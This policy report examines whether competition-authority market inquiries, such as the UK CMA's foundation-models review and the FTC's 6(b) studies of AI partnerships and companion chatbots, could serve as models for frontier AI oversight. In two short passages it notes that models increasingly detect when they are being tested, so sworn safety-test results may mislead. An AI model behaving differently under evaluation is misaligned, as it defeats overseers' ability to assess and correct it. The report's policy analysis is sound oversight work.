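# Market investigations by competition authorities as a model for frontier AI oversight

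## What market inquiries are and what frontier AI oversight lacks

A market inquiry is a public authority's study of a whole market or sector, made without first suspecting a particular firm of breaking the law. Competition authorities, which police cartels, monopolies and mergers, have long had the power to conduct such inquiries. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got this power in 1914. In most inquiries, the authority can order companies to answer questions and seek penalties against those that refuse. Governments might use something similar to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones.

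The few companies that build frontier AI models also hold much of the evidence about what could go wrong with them. A developer has the incident logs and can see how an unreleased model scored on tests of abilities such as hacking, how its own staff use the model, and how often the safeguards fail. Outsiders see what the developer chooses to publish and what emerges after the model is released to the public, when some of the harm that a regulator wanted to prevent may already have happened.

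### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the government's side of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change fast, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. The report is the second edition of an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

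Part of the dilemma comes from gaps in the science. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. An authority cannot close these gaps by ordering disclosure, because nobody has the missing information.

The rest of the dilemma comes from what Bengio and colleagues call information asymmetries, which would remain even if the science were complete. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of their reasons are good, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but secrecy can also hide bad practice. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they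 sell. Outsiders can't get around this by building their own copy, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A power to ask compulsory questions could plausibly shrink this part of the dilemma.

The gap covers company decisions as well as models. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such practices work, partly because so little incident reporting exists. They also found no established way to check, before a model is released, its developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

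Bengio and colleagues' evidence stops in December 2025, and their account of what models can do is already out of date. Their account of who holds the information is less dated, although by that date China, the EU and the US had begun to introduce some disclosure and incident-reporting measures, and the EU's AI Act contains investigative powers. They recommend no policies, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, asks policymakers to establish more "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

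### How an inquiry differs from a case, a merger review and a reporting duty

Authorities have other ways of getting information out of companies, and people easily confuse them with market inquiries.

An enforcement case starts from a suspected breach of the law. Under the EU's competition procedure law, *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (EUR-Lex consolidated version, 2003), the European Commission can order a firm to end an infringement it has found and fine the firm up to 10% of its yearly turnover. In the US, even the FTC's investigative tool is tied to suspected wrongdoing. The consumer protection provisions in govinfo's *Civil investigative demands* limit the FTC's civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, to inquiries into whether someone is or has been engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. This is a serious restriction for frontier AI, because a developer could be withholding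 an alarming test result without having broken any law, and then there would be no case to open.

In a merger review the firms come to the authority. The FTC (2025), in an overview of its own powers, describes how this works in the US: companies planning a large enough deal must notify the government and wait, and the government can extend the wait by sending a "second request" for more information. Strictly speaking the companies need not answer. They just can't lawfully complete the deal until they do, which is a strong reason to answer quickly. A market inquiry has no deal to hold up. (A rule that made developers wait for clearance before releasing a model would have the same kind of leverage as merger review, and would be a different instrument from an inquiry.)

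Under standing reporting duties, the legislature decides in advance what firms must file. American drug manufacturers, for instance, must send the FTC certain agreements with competitors within ten business days of signing. The FTC neither approves nor rejects them. Such duties work well when lawmakers already know which facts will matter. In a market inquiry, the authority writes questions for the occasion and can ask about things legislators had not thought of. The two overlap somewhat, because the statute behind the FTC's studies also lets the agency demand annual reports.

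### Six kinds of inquiry, four questions

Market inquiries also vary a good deal, mainly in what may start an inquiry, whom the authority can compel, what it can make them produce, and what may follow. The table compares the main British, European, American and Australian tools on these four points. CMA stands for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. A remedy is a measure that an authority imposes or recommends to fix a problem it has found.

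| Inquiry | What may start it | Whom it can compel | What they must produce | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA general review (Enterprise Act 2002, section 5) | The CMA's need for information relevant to its functions | Nobody | Nothing; the CMA relies on volunteers and its own research | A report, or a formal market study |
| UK market study (section 5, plus a published notice) | A possible adverse effect on consumers | Any person | Documents and testimony; from businesses, also estimates, forecasts and other information | Recommendations, or a market investigation |
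| UK market investigation (Enterprise Act 2002, Part 4) | Reasonable grounds to suspect that a feature of a market harms competition | Any person | As for a market study | Binding remedies |
| EU sector inquiry (Regulation 1/2003, Article 17) | Circumstances suggesting that competition may be restricted or distorted | Firms and associations of firms | Information, copies of agreements, access to premises and records | A report; separate cases against firms |
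| FTC study (FTC Act, section 6(b)) | No set trigger | Most businesses, with exceptions such as banks | Written reports and answers, under oath if the FTC wishes | A public report; recommendations to Congress |
| Australian directed inquiry (Competition and Consumer Act 2010, Part VIIA) | A minister's direction or approval | People with relevant information or documents | Information, documents, evidence at hearings | A report to the minister |

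In the British rows, the CMA's power to compel answers can depend on a formality. Section 5 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* (2002) gives the CMA the function of gathering information relevant to its work, which the Act's explanatory notes say "may involve research". This function includes no power to make anybody answer. The CMA used it for its review of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks.

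Once the CMA publishes a market study notice, it is still working under section 5, but *Enterprise Act 2002, Section 174* (2002) lets it summon any person to give evidence, on oath if necessary, and demand documents. It can also order any business to supply estimates and forecasts, so it isn't limited to existing documents. Each notice using these powers must state its purpose and the possible consequences of ignoring it. The CMA cannot demand anything that a court could not compel in civil proceedings. It has the same powers during a market investigation and while it is considering whether to open one.

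The European Commission needs some sign that competition may be restricted or distorted before it begins a sector inquiry. The threshold is low, since Article 17 of Regulation 1/2003 lists trade trends, rigid prices and "other circumstances". Once an inquiry begins, the Commission has broad powers. It can send a simple request for information, which firms may decline to answer but may not answer falsely, or it can require the information by formal decision. It can inspect business premises, copy records and ask staff to explain them. Formal interviews need the interviewee's consent. The Commission cannot search other premises, such as directors' homes, because Article 21, which allows such searches on reasonable suspicion, does not apply to sector inquiries. It may publish a report at the end, but it cannot impose remedies through the inquiry and must use its enforcement powers to change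 a firm's behaviour.

Of the six powers, the FTC's has the least demanding condition for starting an inquiry. The FTC reads section 6(b) as allowing wide-ranging studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose". In the text that govinfo publishes, the FTC may ask about a company's organisation, business, conduct, practices and management. On its face, that would include how an AI developer decides whether a model is safe to release. The FTC does not need to suspect a violation, but it can obtain less than it can with a civil investigative demand. Section 6(b) refers to reports and written answers, whereas a civil investigative demand can also require testimony and physical objects. Companies can petition the FTC to limit or quash an order, and it may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

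In Australia, a minister must direct or approve each of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's directed inquiries, which the commission holds under a part of the law that Parliament wrote for price surveillance. An inquiry that begins this way has the government's backing, which may help when the report comes out. The drawback is that a minister who would rather not know the findings can stop an inquiry from starting.

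The British and European triggers in the table concern competition or consumers, so a government that wanted an inquiry into, for example, biological weapons risk would probably have to write a new trigger, even if it borrowed other parts of these laws. The "must produce" column consists almost entirely of documents, answers and testimony. None of these provisions expressly lets the authority order a new model evaluation, meaning a test run on the AI model to find out what it can do or how it behaves. An inquiry into frontier AI may need evidence that does not exist until someone runs such a test.

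Some of these rules are under revision. In January 2026 the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* proposed shortening market reviews and strengthening the CMA's powers to investigate algorithms. The plan would merge the UK's two stages into one. The CMA strongly agreed, noting in its response that the split is left over from when two separate bodies did the work. The law firm Linklaters welcomed the change in *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*, since the present system allows more than three years of formal investigation, but wondered whether the CMA could still deliver big remedies in less time. The CMA kept using the existing tool in the meantime. *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* (Cardell, 2026) gave emerging findings in late November from a study launched in March.

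The EU is also reconsidering its antitrust procedures. The European Commission acknowledges in *EU Antitrust procedural rules*, its page on the reform, that digitalisation has tested tools designed for paper-based investigations. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), a proposal was due in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow in 2027 at the earliest.

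### When an inquiry counts as a workable model

The rest of this report judges inquiries by their results rather than by the breadth of their formal powers. An inquiry is a workable model for frontier AI oversight if it reveals facts that outsiders lacked, early enough and reliably enough to act on. This test deliberately excludes remedies, so an authority that can only publish may still pass, provided that another body, such as a legislature or a safety regulator, can use what it found.

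The requirement of new facts rules out a report whose contents a diligent reader could have put together from company blogs and press coverage, even if it is clear, well organised and took an authority a year to produce. Such a report can be useful, but it does not reduce the information asymmetry. Judging this part of the test involves some guesswork, because a fact that first appeared in an official report might have come out anyway through a lawsuit or a leak.

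Whether facts arrive in time depends on which decision they are meant to inform. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. A UK market study may run for twelve months, and a developer can release several models in that time, so a study of any one model's test scores risks describing a model the company has already replaced. Other facts might still be true a year or two later, such as who inside a company can stop a release, whether anyone has ever done so, and what the company counts as an incident. A slow inquiry could be good enough for those.

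Legal powers help most with the reliability of answers, but only to a degree. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can fine a firm up to 1% of its yearly turnover for a false or misleading answer. Where it has demanded information by decision, it can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the firm fails to provide it. The FTC can go to court over an unanswered 6(b) order, and a company that still hasn't complied thirty days after a notice of default becomes liable for a daily penalty. These penalties should discourage lying and stalling, but they do much less to prevent honest errors. A developer can truthfully report under oath that a model passed its safety tests, even if the model had detected that it was being tested or the tests were poor. To catch that, an authority would need the methods and raw results behind the answer, people able to interpret them,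 and quite possibly access to the model.

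## Reviews that rely on voluntary evidence: the UK study of foundation models

The CMA's review of foundation models is a good test of how much an authority can learn about AI companies without forcing them to answer. The CMA opened the review on 4 May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT was released, using its general function of gathering information. The government had just asked British regulators to work out how they would support the safe development of AI, and the review was part of the CMA's reply. Submissions were due by 2 June. According to its case page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA published a report on 18 September 2023, an update paper on 11 April 2024 and a longer technical report five days later.

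### Whether anyone had to answer

In its launch document, also called *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA invited anyone interested to write in. It also planned to read existing research, hold meetings and send "short information requests" to AI labs, suppliers of computing power and data, customers, investors and academics. By September 2023 it had heard from more than 70 stakeholders. In the second round, described in *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), the CMA met over 30 stakeholders, ran a workshop for 45 academics and civil society representatives, held discussions in the US, and had about 20 further conversations in 2024.

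The CMA never says outright whether those information requests were compulsory, but they almost certainly weren't. The timetable on the case page doesn't include the market study notice that the CMA would have needed to compel answers, and the launch document cites no power to demand information and contains no warning about ignoring a request. However, a summary on JD Supra, a website that carries law firms' articles, lists the requests separately from "voluntary submissions", which might suggest that they were compulsory.

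Although companies gave evidence voluntarily, the CMA told them that it might use the evidence in its competition or consumer enforcement or pass it to another regulator, and that freedom of information law might require the CMA to disclose some of it. Companies therefore had some reason to be careful about what they said. The CMA also said that it did not intend to publish summaries of the evidence, so outsiders cannot see how careful the companies were.

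Many of the facts in the resulting reports were already public. The short version of the September report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), put the computing cost of one Meta model at $4 million and of a much larger model, Megatron-Turing NLG, at $100 million. The CMA took these estimates from an article on the website Towards Data Science and a blog post by the AI company Hugging Face. It took its count of foundation models, over 330 by April 2024, from a public tracker at Stanford University, and warned in a footnote that the tracker might have missed private models. It repeated developers' own test results on which models were best, such as Google's claim that Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on several benchmarks. The CMA labelled these as claims, but had no test results of its own to compare them with.

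The CMA's map of AI partnerships has the same weakness. The CMA found more than 90 partnerships formed since 2019 between six large technology companies (Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia) and companies that build or use foundation models. Most did not appear to involve buying half or more of the smaller company, and often several of the six had backed the same one. The map was useful because it showed the growing ties between these companies without anyone having to wait for a lawsuit. But the CMA drew it from public sources and left out several Apple investments because it could not confirm whether they involved foundation models, which a single compulsory question to Apple would probably have settled.

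### What the CMA studied and what it left out

The review covered competition to build foundation models, the models' effect on other markets such as online search and office software, and consumer protection, mainly false or misleading output. Its work on competition included access to computing power, data, skilled staff and money, and whether developers release models openly.

The CMA excluded the risks of artificial general intelligence and wider questions of AI alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what their designers intend, except where these bore on consumer protection. It also set aside jobs, copyright, privacy, online safety rules, public investment in computing for research, and any detailed study of chip supply. It gave the same reason for all of these: other authorities or the government were better placed to handle them. (It did look at the role of AI chips in the second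 round.)

That gap comes from the CMA's legal remit, and an AI authority could run the same kind of review with safety as its subject. The CMA's few comments on safety suggest what such a review might contain. The full September report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), listed four concerns: misuse, misinformation, bias and misalignment. It cited published research for each and attributed none of them to developers' disclosures. It added that competition might produce too little investment in safety, in which case wider regulation might be needed. It noted that openly released models could help competition but make safety measures harder to maintain. As an interim step, it suggested finding ways for regulators to "audit, interrogate and understand" foundation models, which goes well beyond inviting submissions.

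### Scenarios instead of forecasts

The market was too new for the CMA to say whether competition was failing, so it described a range of possible futures. In the best future for model development, several independent developers would compete at the frontier, and both open and closed models would be available. In the worst, a handful of firms would control the leading models, keep them closed and impose unfair prices and terms. The CMA then asked what would push the market towards either outcome.

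On computing power, for example, the CMA noted that larger models trained with more of it tended to perform better but cost more. It did not know whether performance would keep improving with size. If it did, only the richest companies and those with partnerships might be able to keep up, but more companies could compete if smaller models turned out to be good enough for many uses. The CMA concluded that the market was more likely to sustain a range of developers if all of them could get computing power on fair commercial terms.

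The scenarios are a reasonable way to organise uncertainty, and they show an authority what to watch. They are also very hard to prove wrong. The CMA says in a footnote that "we do not claim that any of these options will materialise", and it attached no probabilities to the outcomes. Most of the report's conclusions take the form "the market is more likely to develop well if...". An inquiry into frontier AI that used scenarios in this way would need some measurable warning signs to tell which scenario had arrived.

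### From seven principles to six

The September 2023 report proposed seven principles for the industry. *Guiding the development of AI*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists them as accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. Roughly, the CMA wanted developers to have access to the inputs they needed, and customers to have a variety of models and be able to switch between them. It wanted powerful firms not to abuse their position, for instance by tying their AI services to other products. It also wanted users to know what the models could and couldn't do, and someone to be answerable when things went wrong.

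By April 2024 the CMA had dropped flexibility as a separate principle, leaving six. It also rewrote the accountability principle after hearing from stakeholders. It accepted that users can be responsible for what they do with a model, but expected developers and the businesses using their models to plan for misuse. It also tied accountability more closely to disclosure, saying that developers are responsible for giving the businesses that build on their models enough accurate information to judge the risks. The CMA "urged" firms to follow the principles but had no power to enforce the principles themselves, although existing competition and consumer law covers some of the same conduct.

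Its tone had changed more than its principles. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* (2024), quotes the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, as saying that the authority had begun out of curiosity and now had "real concerns". The CMA named three risks to competition:

- Firms that control critical inputs, such as computing power, data and expertise, might restrict access to them to protect themselves from rivals.
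- Powerful incumbents might use their hold on existing consumer or business markets to distort people's choice of AI services.
- Partnerships between the major players might strengthen or extend the market power that they already had.

### The CMA's expectations against the market of 2026

The CMA's worry about cost has held up well. It wrote in 2023 that if models kept growing, only the largest firms or those with computing partnerships might be able to build competitive ones. The strongest public models at the end of 2026 come from Google, which has its own data centres, and from OpenAI and Anthropic, which got money and computing power from the big cloud companies. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, and Alphabet up to $205 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Those budgets cover much more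 than training models, so they aren't comparable with the CMA's $100 million estimate, but they give a sense of who can afford to take part. But OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies that compete fiercely with Google, which looks more like the CMA's good scenario. It is difficult to judge from outside whether they get their computing power on "fair commercial terms", because much depends on private contracts.

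The CMA was less sure about open models, and in 2023 it could not tell whether developers would keep releasing competitive ones. They have, and the best now trail the leading closed models by some months. The best open models are now Chinese, which the CMA does not seem to have expected. The six leading developers it named for its next round of consultation were all American. Companies that already deal with the authority contribute the most to a voluntary review, which may partly explain why the CMA did not expect this, though many people who did not rely on such evidence were also surprised.

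Advertising is a smaller case but a clearer success. In 2023 the CMA knew of no developer using advertising to shape a model's answers, but it warned that this could happen and that hidden advertising might break consumer law. More than two years later, in early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. The company says it labels them and keeps them separate from the answers, so they are not the abuse the CMA described, but the CMA was right to identify advertising as something to watch.

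The 2024 report also briefly discusses AI systems that carry out many steps with little human supervision. Stakeholders had told the CMA to expect these agents, which now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI had already published a paper on governing agents, which the CMA cited. In all these cases, the review was early enough to be useful to a government, but it did poorly at revealing facts that outsiders lacked, since a well-read analyst could have raised the same points.

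### The merger reviews that followed

The CMA had a stronger tool for investigating partnerships in merger law, which allows it to demand documents. It had invited comments on Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in December 2023, before it published its concerns. The law firm Cooley reported in *CMA Reports Signal Tighter Scrutiny of AI Model Markets* (2024) that the CMA suspected some companies of structuring investments to avoid merger control and had stepped up its use of its merger powers.

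The CMA looked at five deals. To review a deal as a merger, it must find that one business has gained at least "material influence" over another, and that the deal is large enough in the UK by turnover or market share. In May 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's investment of about $16 million in Mistral, a French developer, did not give Microsoft material influence. In September it found that Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic fell outside the rules because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of UK supply were too small. In November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

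The CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It cleared the merger in September 2024 after an initial investigation because it concluded that Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to reduce competition much.

The OpenAI case took almost fifteen months, ending in March 2025. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control of its policy, so there was no new merger to review. Press releases alone could not have established who had influence over this frontier developer.

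None of the five reviews led to an in-depth investigation or a remedy. Four of the five were decided on whether merger law applied, without reaching the question of harm to competition, so the outcomes don't show that the CMA's concerns were unfounded. The CMA had identified a risk through its voluntary study, but merger review was poorly suited to following it up. An AI authority could face the same problem if it identified a dangerous practice through a general review but its binding powers covered only, for example, models already on sale.

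The CMA did not open a market study or market investigation into foundation models after the review. Its investigation of cloud services, which supply much of the computing power for AI, was already under way. The CMA says on its case page that it continues to monitor AI markets and may publish further updates.

### France's opinion on generative AI

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ran a similar exercise a few months later. It opened its inquiry on its own initiative on 8 February 2024 and published an opinion 141 days later, on 28 June. The CMA's first report took 137 days. The authority's listing for *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024) classes it as a sector inquiry but describes a consultation. Its slides, *The Competitive Functioning of the Generative AI Sector* (2024), report questionnaire responses from around 40 stakeholders and 10 associations, meetings with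 companies and public bodies, and a hearing on 29 May.

*Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by France's Autorité de la concurrence, was narrower and more specific than the CMA's study. It concentrated on how large digital companies might use their position in chips, cloud services and data, and touched only incidentally on consumer services. The CMA wrote principles for the industry, while the Autorité made ten proposals, several addressed to named public bodies. For example, it asked the European Commission to consider whether cloud marketplaces for AI models should come under the EU's special rules for the largest digital platforms. It also raised specific concerns, such as the industry's dependence on Nvidia's chip-programming software.

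Like the CMA, the authority had trouble assessing partnerships. It complained that a lack of transparency in the agreements made it hard to tell whether they were likely to harm competition. To get more information in future, it proposed that the Commission add questions about minority investments to a form that the largest platforms already have to file when they make acquisitions. In effect, the authority had learned from a consultation where a reporting duty was needed.

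According to the opinion, almost none of the participants expressed any specific concern about collusion between AI companies. There may well have been no collusion, but companies that were colluding would be unlikely to mention it, and the Autorité de la concurrence sensibly kept collusion on its list of risks. The opinion also includes the fact that Google used publishers' content to train its Bard model without notifying them, but this came from a separate enforcement case, in which the authority fined Google €250 million. MLex reports that the authority has announced a further sector inquiry, on AI chatbots.

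### What companies would volunteer about frontier risk

A voluntary review of frontier AI safety could collect each developer's stated position, ask the obvious follow-up questions, and map who supplies whom with money and computing power. It would probably be best at bringing out disagreements, because companies are often happy to explain what is wrong with a rival's approach. One developer told the CMA that makers of closed models can build in several layers of safeguards and monitor for harm, while bad actors can strip the safeguards from open models. Another stakeholder replied that openness makes models easier for outsiders to examine, so users can report problems. Neither point was secret, but a government choosing between rules for open and closed models would want to hear both sides answer each other.

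A voluntary review would do much worse on facts that a company would rather keep to itself, such as a failed safety test, a serious incident that never became public, or a release that went ahead over internal objections. Suppose an authority asked six developers how often managers had overruled their safety teams, and only the three with the best records replied. Even if all three answered truthfully, the published average would look misleadingly reassuring. The authority would have no good way of correcting it, because it couldn't assume that the silent companies had bad records. A company might also stay silent because it was busy, or because its lawyers always advise silence. This was less of a problem for the CMA's questions about market structure, because it could check many of the answers against public announcements. There are far fewer public records of what happens inside an AI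 lab.

The main argument for accepting these limits is that cooperation is faster and gets franker answers. The CMA's first report came quickly, whereas a formal UK market study can take a year. Some of that speed must have come from its modest aim of producing an early understanding and some draft principles. But it's also true that nobody could delay it by going to court over a demand for documents.

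Candour is harder to assess. An engineer in an informal meeting may well speculate about things that a lawyer would remove from a sworn answer. In 2023, people told the CMA that developers would probably never eliminate false output, an admission that would not have helped sell the models. It has held up so far. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated in an October 2026 test of seven chatbots. But the CMA kept the submissions private and rarely said who had told it what, so outsiders cannot compare what companies said in those meetings with what they would have said under compulsion.

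The companies also knew that the CMA could turn its review into a formal market study, and the CMA closed the 2023 report by saying that it was "ready to intervene where necessary". A developer that refused to engage would have risked being asked the same questions again, with penalties for not answering. An AI authority without such powers might find companies much less forthcoming than the CMA did.

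## Compulsory written reports: the US Federal Trade Commission's AI studies

Since January 2024, the FTC has twice used section 6(b) to compel answers from leading AI developers. The first study covered their partnerships with cloud companies, and the report came out within a year. In the second, the FTC is asking companies how they test companion chatbots for harm before and after release. This study comes closer than any other 6(b) study to the evidence a frontier AI authority would want, but the FTC has not yet published any findings.

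### How a 6(b) study works

A study starts when the commissioners adopt a resolution that sets the subject and authorises staff to compel answers. The resolution for the chatbot study, dated 10 September 2025, covers the "Advertising, Safety, and Data Handling Practices" of companies that offer AI companions.

Each company then receives an order. For the chatbot study, the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) contains 23 numbered questions, some with ten or more parts. A company has 45 days to file its answers, and an official who prepared or supervised them must swear to them. If the company can't answer a question fully, it must provide what it has and explain what is missing and why. It must also hand over every document it relied on for its answers, including any not requested in the questions, so that staff can compare the answers with the documents.

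The 45 days are partly for negotiation. Within the first 14, the company has to contact FTC staff, list any questions it can't fully answer because it lacks the information, and name whoever has it. The FTC tells the company to arrange a meeting as soon as possible and encourages it to suggest narrower searches or different definitions that would still meet the FTC's needs. The FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice* lets the heads of its Office of Policy Planning, which often runs 6(b) studies, change the terms of compliance themselves and allow more time for a petition to limit or quash the order. The Commission must then rule on the petition within 40 days.

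Some narrowing is probably unavoidable. In the chatbot order, for example, the FTC demands every complaint about harm that a company has received since January 2022, with users' identities removed. A company with hundreds of millions of users might have more complaints than FTC staff could read. But the FTC and the companies bargain in private, so readers of the eventual report may not know which questions the FTC softened or dropped.

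The penalty for not answering is small. The Federal Register (2025) gives the maximum as $698 a day. It stayed there in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the inflation figure needed to raise it, as the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. A company that refused to answer for a year would therefore owe at most about $255,000. The European Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover, which is about $1.4 million a day for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales. The greater risk for a large American company is a federal court order to comply, because defying it could lead to a finding of contempt.

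The FTC does not use companies' answers for law enforcement, but a study can influence which cases it brings later, according to *AI companion bots* (2025), a briefing on the chatbot study by the law firm DLA Piper. The briefing quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later, targeted investigations show that a company broke the law. A sensible company will therefore have its lawyers review every answer, which will probably make the answers less frank.

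Most studies end in a staff report. The law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets, and in the chatbot order the agency also promises to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form and to give ten days' notice before disclosing anything that a company has marked confidential. Aggregation and anonymity work well enough in an industry with dozens of similar firms, but they would be awkward for frontier AI. An average across four developers could let each of them estimate the others' figures, and a description of an unusual safety failure might identify the company without naming it. The FTC might have to leave out the most useful facts, or share them only with people authorized to see them.

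### Why the orders go to nine companies or fewer

The AI partnerships study had five recipients, the chatbot study has seven, and a study of personalized pricing that the FTC opened in October 2026 has nine. The Paperwork Reduction Act is probably why each has fewer than ten. It requires a federal agency to get OMB's approval before putting a set of questions to ten or more entities within twelve months. To get approval, the agency must estimate the burden on recipients and show that it has chosen the least burdensome way of getting the information. Without this approval, nobody has to answer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA)*.

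In a notice about electronic cigarettes, the FTC (2016) said that it needed clearance under the rule because it planned to send 6(b) orders to more than nine separately incorporated companies. It wanted sales and marketing figures from up to 15 companies a year. It had first asked for public comments in October 2015 and received 37. In November 2016, more than a year later, it was inviting a second round while it sought OMB's approval, and it still could not send any orders. In January 2025, it proposed a study of about 32 large owners of rental houses and again had to start with two months of public comment, according to the notice on govinfo.

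The rule explains the upper limit on how many companies the FTC studied, but not the exact number in each study. Only five companies were party to the three AI partnerships that the FTC wanted to study. For the chatbot study, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency had picked firms "very selectively, because we didn't want this thing to last forever". Even without the Paperwork Reduction Act, the FTC might not choose to study thirty AI companies, because it would have to read sworn answers and internal documents from each one.

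Because the limit counts separately incorporated companies, one corporate group can count more than once. Meta and its subsidiary Instagram each received a chatbot order, so the seven orders reached six groups. The FTC also told recipients not to seek information held by separately incorporated subsidiaries, although they must hand over any such information they already have. It doesn't say why, but a plausible reason is that passing a question on to several subsidiaries might push the total past nine. Under this instruction, a developer that kept its safety testing in a separate company could give an incomplete answer without breaking any rule.

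For frontier AI, nine orders would cover the American companies that build the strongest models. They wouldn't cover all twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, let alone the cloud providers, chip makers and outside testers that hold other evidence. The law counts each collection of information separately, so the FTC could perhaps get around the limit by running separate studies of developers and cloud providers with different questions, though lawyers would probably dispute how different the questions had to be.

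Seeking clearance has advantages too, if the authority can wait. The FTC has published figures on cigarette sales and marketing for many years, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2020) sought to renew its clearance to keep demanding them. An AI authority could use the same route for annual questions, such as how many serious incidents each developer had recorded. Public comment can also improve the questions. In the e-cigarette consultation, one manufacturer warned the FTC that the figures would not be meaningful without the small vape shops that accounted for much of the market. Another company worried that the study would make people think its products were dangerous. The FTC replied that it was asking only about sales and marketing, not health or safety, but an AI safety authority could not say the same.

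### What the AI partnerships study found

On 25 January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The orders concerned Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Alphabet's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. According to the FTC's account of the study, its staff wanted to understand how the partnerships worked, everything the partners were exchanging besides money, and what the partnerships might mean for competition and consumers.

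The staff report came out on 17 January 2025, just under a year after the orders. It used company information available to staff up to September 2024 and public information up to publication. In its summary, the FTC said that the cloud companies held significant stakes in the developers and rights to some of their revenue. Depending on the deal, they also had rights to be consulted about a developer's decisions, to exercise some control over it, or to be its exclusive partner. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services, and in return they got large amounts of computing power at a discount.

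Much of this outline was already public. FTC staff acknowledged that the press had reported the exchanges of resources between the partners, and wrote that the deals "reportedly" included commitments by the developers to spend billions on cloud services. A diligent analyst could have written a fair summary of the three partnerships without the orders.

In the internal documents, an employee of one cloud company complained that "scarce GPU resources" (the chips that AI models run on) "are being disproportionately used by a few large customers", and that steep discounts were encouraging those customers to hoard the chips. Another cloud company wrote that it might miss out on developing important intellectual property if it waited for its own models to mature, and that by working with a partner "we can more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing" such models. One cloud company described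 the information it got from its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

A company would be unlikely to volunteer the second of these to a competition authority, because it suggests that the investor hoped to learn from a developer whose models might compete with its own. The CMA had based its concerns about the same partnerships on public sources and voluntary evidence, while the FTC could show what people inside the companies were saying about them. Such documents are also more reliable in one respect than answers written for a regulator, because the people who wrote them were trying to persuade colleagues. But a single employee's complaint may not reflect the company's view, and readers of the report can't check how FTC staff chose the quotations.

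Confidentiality weakened the evidence further. The FTC removed the size of the discounts and the name of the partner from the passages above, and it did not identify which cloud companies wrote them. A reader can guess from only three candidates, but a legislator at a hearing could hardly question Amazon about a sentence that Microsoft might have written.

FTC staff also listed questions for future work, including how cloud companies share information between the teams that build AI models, make investments and sell cloud services, and how these companies might steer customers towards their own models. These questions are about the internal conduct of companies that had just answered compulsory orders. The study's narrow scope let the FTC finish quickly but left some of the most important facts for later.

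### Ferguson's dissent and evidence about the future

All five commissioners voted to let staff issue the report, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from the inclusion of section 5, in which staff set out "areas to watch". In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) praised the "valuable insights" that staff had drawn from company documents. He wrote the statement, which Holyoak joined, three days before the change of administration that made him chairman.

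In that section, staff suggested that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for a developer to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that rivals could not get. Ferguson called this speculation. The study had covered only three partnerships between five companies and had taken less than a year. He accepted that speed may have been necessary in such a fast-moving industry, but thought that a quick and narrow study could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future, or even about the partnerships themselves. He pointed out that staff themselves had said that analysing the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

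Ferguson was right about the scope. Nobody can tell from three deals whether cloud companies will deprive other developers of chips, and a long list of what "could" happen is as hard to disprove as the CMA's scenarios were. An official report also gives guesses authority, and a company may then have to answer for them in public.

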